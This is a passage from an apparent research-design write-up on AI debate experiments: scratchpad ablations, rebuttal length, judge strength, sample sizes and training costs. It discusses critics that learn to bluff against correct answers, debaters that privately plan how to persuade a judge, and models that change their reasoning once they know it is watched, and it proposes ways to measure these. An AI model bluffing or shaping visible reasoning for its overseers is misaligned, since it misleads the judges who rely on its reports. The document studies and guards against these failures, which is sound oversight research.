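Khan and colleagues tried a method close to drafting in private. A debater wrote a speech, another model wrote several critiques of it, and the debater revised the speech using the most helpful critique. The judge saw only the revised version. This made debaters more persuasive, but picking the best of several finished speeches worked better for the same number of model calls. The best of 16 speeches beat a combination of four drafts, eight critiques and four revisions. Planning may therefore help a debater, but less than using the same computation to generate more speeches.

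The 16 candidate speeches varied more in persuasiveness when the debater was arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that such a debater has many poor arguments, which selection discards. A scratchpad could similarly help a dishonest debater avoid its weakest arguments. However, selection helped the honest side more in debates, and the dishonest side more with consultants. If scratchpads have a similar effect, they are riskier when nobody argues against the model.

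An important weakness of this analogy is that GPT-4-Turbo both selected the speeches and judged the debates, so the selection drew on the judge's own preferences. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base to select the speeches instead, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately. A debater planning alone has to guess what will convince the judge, so the benefit of planning could depend on how well it guesses.

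The benefit of a scratchpad may also depend on the task. In the Arcadia Alignment study, extra thinking tokens beat debate only on formal proofs, so a scratchpad ablation on a single task could be misleading. However, the proposer used those extra tokens to work on its solution, not to plan a reply to an opponent.

A scratchpad could also make a critic right more often without improving the verdicts much, because better reasoning may not reach the judge. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained with the known answers had this problem. Alongside the MATH experiment, a separate trial tried to imitate training by letting debaters learn from earlier results within the prompt, and the debaters reasoned about how to persuade the judge. Such planning isn't necessarily deceptive, since an honest debater also has to persuade. To tell whether it is, an experimenter has to compare what the debater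 concluded in private with what it said in the debate.

### An ablation with five arms

The simplest design uses proposer-critic debate and varies only the critic's scratchpad. The experimenter reuses the proposer's saved answers in every arm.

| Arm | What the critic writes before its speech | Who else reads it |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Nothing | – |
| Equal tokens | Copied text, as long as the reasoning | Nobody |
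| Private reasoning | Its reasoning | Nobody |
| Shown to the opponent | The same reasoning | Proposer |
| Shown to the judge | The same reasoning | Judge |

In the equal-tokens arm, the critic copies out the question and the solution until it has written as much as it does when reasoning. If it then does as well as with private reasoning, planning did not cause the improvement. Copying is an imperfect control, since rereading the solution might help the critic notice something. To test whether a scratchpad is worth the extra tokens, an experimenter could add an arm in which the critic uses the same number of tokens to write extra speeches and submits the best one.

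Showing the critic's reasoning to the proposer only makes sense if the proposer has a rebuttal, so the private arm needs one too. The critic's reasoning and first speech can stay the same in both arms. If the proposer exposes more bluffs when it can read the scratchpad, the judge should reject fewer correct answers. To test showing the reasoning to the judge, the experimenter adds it to a finished debate from the private arm and asks for a new verdict. Judges tend to favour whoever writes more, so a second version should add the copied text from the equal-tokens arm instead of the reasoning.

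In the first run, the critic should not know that anyone else will read its scratchpad. This run measures how useful the critic's reasoning is to the proposer or the judge when the critic wrote it for itself. Researchers can then warn the critic in a separate run that others will read the scratchpad. If the critic makes fewer false objections after the warning, being observed may have discouraged it from bluffing. But if its reasoning becomes more reassuring while its objections are just as often false, the critic has started using the scratchpad to persuade its readers.

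To turn the reasoning off, the experimenter needs a model whose built-in reasoning users can disable, and has to check that the critic doesn't reason in its speech instead, where the judge can read it. A word limit helps prevent this. Kenton and colleagues' setup would need little change, because they already have versions of their prompts that omit the thinking section and differ only in the final instructions. If the ablation includes training, it also needs a rule to keep the arms distinct. For example, they replaced a player's entire reward with −1 when its reasoning was not in the required format. The judge's reasoning should be the same in every arm, because limiting it made the critic's bluffs more effective in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

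Experimenters can measure bluffing directly by reading the scratchpads. For each correct answer that the critic attacks, they record whether the critic had concluded in its scratchpad that the answer was right. This lets them tell these bluffs from mistakes, which they can't do from the speech alone. The count may miss some bluffs, since a model's written reasoning can omit what led to its speech.

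When debaters are assigned sides, an experimenter can test who benefits from a scratchpad by giving one to both debaters, to neither, only to the honest debater (who argues for the correct answer), or only to the dishonest one. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time with no scratchpads, 81% when only the honest debater has one, and 70% when only the dishonest debater does. The scratchpad then helps the honest debater slightly more than the dishonest one, and if the two effects add up, giving one to both would raise accuracy to 76%. An experimenter who tested only "both" and "neither" would see a one-point gain and might conclude that scratchpads hardly matter.

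### Separating ability from persuasion

The main confound is that reasoning makes a debater better at the task, which widens the capability gap. If judges are more accurate when debaters reason privately, a stronger debater with no scratchpad might have produced the same improvement.

An analysis by Arnesen and colleagues shows how large this effect could be. Before their debater had trained on its own debates, they asked it which answer it would choose to defend. It chose the correct one on 66% of the questions. The judge was right in 82.5% of the debates on those questions and 65.7% on the rest. Suppose a scratchpad raised the debater's score from 66% to 80% and the judge's two accuracies stayed the same. The judge's overall accuracy would rise from 76.8% to 79.1%, even if the debater planned its speeches no better. The real rise would probably be smaller, because the questions the debater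 newly got right would be harder than the others.

To separate the two effects, the experimenter measures the critic-judge margin again in each arm. The judge's score without help is the same throughout, so any change in the margin comes from the critic. It is easiest to use accuracy here, because it is a simple average over questions and macro-F1 is not. Let k be the share of answers that the critic classifies correctly, r the judge's accuracy when the critic is right, and w the judge's accuracy when the critic is wrong. Then

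judge's accuracy = k × r + (1 − k) × w

In the invented example below, the judge is right 70% of the time without a critic.

| | No reasoning | Private reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's accuracy (k) | 78% | 88% |
| Critic-judge margin, in points | 8 | 18 |
| Judge's accuracy when the critic is right (r) | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's accuracy when the critic is wrong (w) | 40% | 20% |
| Judge's accuracy overall | 79.0% | 81.6% |

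The scratchpad raises the judge's accuracy by 2.6 points. With 0 for the arm without reasoning and 1 for the arm with it, this change splits into two parts:

due to ability = (k₁ − k₀) × (r₀ − w₀) = 0.10 × 0.50 = +5.0 points

remainder = k₁ × (r₁ − r₀) + (1 − k₁) × (w₁ − w₀) = 0 + 0.12 × (−0.20) = −2.4 points

The critic is right more often, which alone would have added five points. But when it is wrong, the judge now believes it more often, which cancels almost half the benefit. The margin grew by 10 points, so an experimenter who looked only at the margin and the overall gain would miss this harm.

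Some of that harm may not be real, because the questions that the critic still gets wrong after reasoning are probably the hardest ones, and the judge would do badly on them even without the scratchpad. The experimenter can check this by comparing the judge's accuracy on the same questions in both arms. Suppose the scratchpad corrects the critic on 10% of all questions, leaves it wrong on 12% and causes no new errors. Without the scratchpad, the judge is right on 52% of the first group and 30% of the second, or 40% overall, as in the table. With it, the judge is right on 90% and 20%. The corrected critiques therefore add 0.10 × 0.38, or 3.8 points, and the more persuasive wrong ones subtract 0.12 × 0.10, or 1.2 points. The net gain is still 2.6 points, but the harm is half as large as it first appeared.

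Even this comparison doesn't show whether the corrected critiques helped because the critic knew the right answer or because it had planned how to explain it. One more arm can separate these two explanations. The critic first classifies the answer and writes notes on its reasons, without knowing that there will be a debate. In the new arm, it receives those notes for the debate and has to speak immediately. In the private arm, it receives the same notes but can also plan its speech in a scratchpad. As long as the critic keeps the verdict in its notes, the margin is the same in both arms, so any difference in the judge's accuracy comes from the planning.

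Detecting effects this small takes a large experiment. The ten-point drop is on questions where the critic is wrong in both arms. If the judge's verdicts differ between the arms on a fifth of those questions, the formula for paired comparisons gives a required sample of about 150 questions of this type. They make up only 12% of the set in this example, so the experimenter would need about 1,240 questions in total.

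## Testing length, scratchpad and gap in one experiment

An experimenter could test debate length, private scratchpads and the capability gap one at a time, keeping the other two fixed. The results would apply generally only if each setting had the same effect whatever the other two were. Several published results suggest that AI debate has interactions, meaning that the effect of one setting depends on another.

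### When one setting changes the effect of another

In this invented example, adding a rebuttal makes no difference to a strong judge but raises a weak judge's accuracy by six points.

| Judge | Critique only | Critique and rebuttal | Effect of the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Weak | 68% | 74% | +6 |

An experimenter would leave out rebuttals after testing only the strong judge, but would recommend them for all judges after testing only the weak one. The average effect is three points, which is wrong for both judges. The interaction is the six-point difference between the two effects.

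The closest real case comes from training runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a rebuttal helped only after they weakened the judge. Elasky and colleagues measured another interaction directly. For the larger Qwen pair, they tried two judges with two prompts each and recorded debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points.

| Judge | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 7.3 |
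| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The simpler prompt alone cuts the gain from debate by 6.7 points from 14.0, and the stronger judge alone cuts it by 10.7. With both changes, the measured gain was 1.9, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If the two effects added up, the gain would have been 14.0 − 6.7 − 10.7 = −3.4, and debate would look harmful. The effects overlap because each change raises the judge's score without a critic, and that score has an upper limit.

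Length and scratchpads may interact too. Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' reasoning to save money, so its critics reasoned in front of the judge. A critic would often list several flaws, realise that they weren't flaws, and only then find a real one, by which time the judge had become suspicious. With a scratchpad, the critic could have discarded the false starts in private. The judge also gave its verdict in a single token, with no reasoning of its own. Both choices could make a rebuttal more useful than usual, so the gain from rebuttals on programming and grid puzzles might shrink with scratchpads and a judge that reasons, but nobody has tested this.

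An interaction can also arise because a strong judge has fewer errors to correct. Suppose a rebuttal corrects a fifth of any judge's errors and causes no new ones. A judge with 90% accuracy rises to 92%, and a judge with 70% accuracy rises to 76%. The interaction is four percentage points, although the rebuttal corrects the same share of each judge's errors.

### A grid of 18 cells

The design below uses proposer-critic debate and tries every combination of the three settings.

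| Setting | Versions |
|---|---|
| Length | Critic's opening only; one round of rebuttals; two rounds of rebuttals |
| Critic's private scratchpad | Off; on |
| Judge | Weak; middle; strong |

This makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 cells. With the same 500 questions in each, there are 9,000 debates to judge. Testing one setting at a time would take only six cells, but it couldn't show whether the settings interact.

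The debaters write only 1,000 full-length debates, 500 with the scratchpad and 500 without. The experimenter cuts each one at two points to get the shorter versions, and all three judges read the resulting 3,000 transcripts, which gives 9,000 judgments. The prompt should tell both debaters that the debate may end after any round, so that their opening speeches suit every length. If length matters, two follow-up tests are worthwhile: one in which the debaters know the length in advance, and one in which debates with different numbers of rounds have the same total number of words.

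The three judges should come from one model family and differ mainly in size. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some model judges and harmed others that had started with almost the same accuracy. With three unrelated judges, the experimenter therefore couldn't separate the effect of the capability gap from the effects of other differences between the models. A judge from another family can read the same transcripts later.

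The experimenter chooses the 500 questions by having the proposer answer a larger set, then keeping 250 it answered correctly and 250 it answered wrongly. A judge that accepts every answer then scores 50%, so plain accuracy can serve as the main measure. In a later analysis, Elasky and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which also gives correct and wrong answers equal weight. Debate's gains for the three successful pairs were between 13.1 and 14.3 points. The selection doesn't favour any cell, since every cell uses the same saved answers. But it makes wrong answers more common than in practice, so the experimenter should publish the four counts for each cell.

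Several other things have to stay the same in all 18 cells:

- the debater model, its version and its sampling temperature
- the limit on each speech, for example 100 words
- the judge's prompt and how much the judge may reason
- the rule for retrying a failed request

The debaters speak simultaneously in each round, but the judge has to read one of them first. Elasky and colleagues always put the critic second, which would help the critic if the judge favoured whatever it read last. It is better to put the critic's rebuttal first on a random half of the questions and to keep each question's rebuttal order the same in every cell. The critic necessarily comes last in the shortest debates, so adding a round changes which debater the judge reads last on half the questions. Comparing the two halves shows whether an apparent effect of length comes from the reading order.

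Longer debates also fail more often, for example because a model exceeds its output limit. If the experimenter dropped those questions only from the cells where they failed, the long debates might lose their hardest questions and look better than they are. Elasky and colleagues compared formats only on questions that every format had completed, which excluded less than 5% of each dataset. The same rule would probably exclude more questions with 18 cells. If each cell failed on a random 1% of questions, about 17% of the questions would be missing from at least one cell, so the experimenter should start with about 600 questions to keep about 500.

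As a baseline, each judge also has to judge the 500 answers without any speeches, which adds 1,500 verdicts. Testing open consultancy at one length would add another 1,500.

### Comparisons to declare in advance

Eighteen cells allow 153 comparisons between pairs of cells. If none of the settings had any effect, about eight of these would still look significant at the 5% level. The experimenter should therefore write down a few comparisons before running the grid and treat everything else as exploratory. Three comparisons cover the likely interactions:

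1. Does one round of rebuttals help the weak judge more than the strong one?
2. Does the scratchpad help the weak judge more than the strong one?
3. Does the scratchpad help more with no rebuttals than with two rounds?

Holm's method corrects for testing all three, and it loses less power than dividing the 5% level equally. The experimenter sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first one that fails. Suppose the p-values are 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. The first passes because it is below 0.0167. The second fails because it is above 0.025. Testing stops there, so the third fails too, although it is below 0.05. When Elasky and colleagues applied the method to their five main comparisons, the three successful pairs remained significant. They ran about 30 comparisons in all and corrected only within groups of related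 ones.

Each question appears 18 times, so the 9,000 verdicts are not independent. The bootstrap should therefore resample questions and keep all 18 verdicts on a question together.

An interaction is harder to detect than a simple effect, since it is a difference between two differences. Let d₁ and d₂ be the shares of verdicts that the rebuttals change for the two judges. If those changes are unrelated, then

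smallest detectable interaction ≈ 2.8 × √((d₁ + d₂) / n)

In the May 2026 experiment, two rounds of rebuttals changed 3.7% of verdicts for the larger Qwen pair and 13.4% for the smaller one. If similar shares of verdicts changed in an experiment with 500 questions, the smallest detectable interaction would be 5.2 points, or 6.0 at the strictest of Holm's three levels. The six-point interaction in the invented example would therefore be only just detectable, and detecting a three-point interaction would require about 2,000 questions.

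With a full grid, the experimenter can measure the first interaction both with and without the scratchpad and average the two. At best, this lowers the smallest detectable interaction from 6.0 points to 4.2. The experimenter should still report the two measurements separately, because the average could hide that a rebuttal helps the weak judge only when the critic has no scratchpad.

### The order of work

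The audit of the critic-judge margin should come first because it takes the fewest resources. The experimenter measures the margin for five or six candidate judges, with the critic's scratchpad on and off. A judge that is already as good as the critic has little to gain from debate, so most such judges can be dropped. One of them should stay in the grid as the strong judge, to serve as a control. If debate helps the control as much as it helps the weak judge, something other than the critic's knowledge is probably responsible.

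The audit also catches judges that fail for technical reasons. Elasky and colleagues tried Qwen3.5-4B as a replacement judge but left out its scores because it too often got stuck repeating itself. When they simplified the prompt for gpt-oss-20B, the share of readable verdicts after a debate fell from over 99% to 87%. Counting the unreadable verdicts as errors could lead an experimenter to mistake a formatting problem for a capability floor.

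The next step is the inference-only grid. In the May 2026 experiment, a full debate with its verdict cost about 6 cents with the larger Qwen pair, so 9,000 debates would cost about $535, or about $14,000 at the prices for the Opus pair. The real costs should be lower for similar judges, because the design reuses most of the speeches.

Best-of-N selection could be an intermediate step between the grid and training, but rebuttals make it expensive. In Arcadia Alignment's longest format, one question took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost about $500. Without rebuttals, the same procedure needs 2,550 calls, or about 5% as many. Best-of-N selection is therefore reasonable for testing a critique before training but poorly suited to comparing debates of different lengths.

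Training comes last and in only a few cells, chosen with the results of the grid. Suppose the grid resembles the invented example, where a rebuttal helps the weak judge and makes no difference to the strong one. A sensible choice is then to train four models, all with scratchpads:

| Judge | Format | Prediction from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Critique only | Lower accuracy |
| Weak | Critique and rebuttal | Higher accuracy |
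| Strong | Critique only | Baseline for the strong judge |
| Strong | Critique and rebuttal | No difference from critique only |

The last cell tests whether inference-only results carry over to training. A rebuttal that changes no verdicts before training could still matter once the critic has learned to bluff. If the two models trained with the strong judge differ in accuracy, the experimenter can't rely on the other null results in the grid and would have to train in those cells too. If their accuracy is equal, the null result has carried over in one case, which makes it more reasonable to skip training in similar cells.

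Training each format for the same number of steps may not make the comparison fair. If each problem trains one random turn, as in Kenton and colleagues' method, adding a rebuttal cuts the share of training spent on solutions from half to a third. The longer format needs 150 steps to get as much training on solutions as the shorter one gets in 100. The MATH experiment trained both roles on every debate, which avoids most of this problem.

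The choice of checkpoint can also distort the comparison. Kenton and colleagues used the same validation answers to pick the best checkpoint in each run and to report its accuracy, which tends to inflate the reported accuracy of runs with noisier curves. Choosing the checkpoint on half of the held-out problems and reporting accuracy on the other half would avoid this. The experimenter should also report accuracy at the end of training.

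Each cell needs at least three runs with different random seeds, and preferably more. If runs with identical settings typically differ from their average by one point, two formats with three runs each would have to differ by about 2.3 points for the difference to be statistically significant. That is more than the entire 2.1-point gain from debate over RLAIF in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. Three seeds could therefore be enough to detect a collapse in accuracy or a large benefit, but equal averages would not prove that a rebuttal has no effect.

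### What the training would cost

In the MATH experiment, the researchers estimated that training cost about $2.50 a step. Each step used 64 questions with eight debates on each, or 512 debates. They assumed four turns per debate and maximum-length speeches, which came to about 5 million tokens read, 2 million written and 4 million used for training per step. A run of 100 steps therefore cost about $250.

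| Plan | Runs | At $250 a run | At ten times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 cells, three seeds each | 54 | $13,500 | $135,000 |
| Four cells, three seeds each | 12 | $3,000 | $30,000 |

The right-hand column matters because larger or newer models can easily cost ten times as much as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in that experiment. The estimate covers only the debaters' tokens, so the judge's verdicts would cost extra. The researchers' first estimates were about ten times too low because they forgot to count the repeated debates on each question. A five-step trial run would cost about $12.50 and reveal a mistake of that size.

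At these prices, training in four cells costs less than a quarter as much as training in all 18. The saving could pay for more seeds in those four cells. Six seeds in each would cost $6,000 in total.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

Some faults in an experiment can be mistaken for effects of length, scratchpads or the gap. One of the hardest to fix is a debater that won't argue for a false answer. In the pilots described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the researchers gave the debater with the false answer a record of the program's run that another copy of Claude had altered to support that answer, but the debater still made obvious mistakes. Carro and colleagues also worried that two debaters trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to stay consistent with a general view of the topic that fitted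 its assigned statement. Letting a critic choose its side avoids the problem, but experiments that assign sides will still have it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts follow speech length | The judge mistakes a longer speech for a better one | Pad one side's speeches with text copied from the question and judge again. If verdicts change, use a stricter word limit |
| Verdicts follow position | The judge favours the first or last speech it reads | Swap the order within each round, judge again and count the changed verdicts |
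| Debaters will not defend false answers | The model refuses to mislead, or the question is so easy that it switches to the true side | Count the speeches that argue for the assigned answer. Try harder questions or another model, or let the critic choose its side |
| The gain vanishes under another prompt | The first prompt lowered the judge's score without a critic, or the second produces unreadable verdicts | Compare the score of each format under both prompts, as well as the gain, and count unreadable verdicts |
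| The judge rejects more and more correct answers during training | The critic has learned to attack every answer | Have a critic from early in training assess the latest solutions. If the judge then accepts more of the correct ones, the later critic is at fault. Try shorter critiques or a rebuttal |
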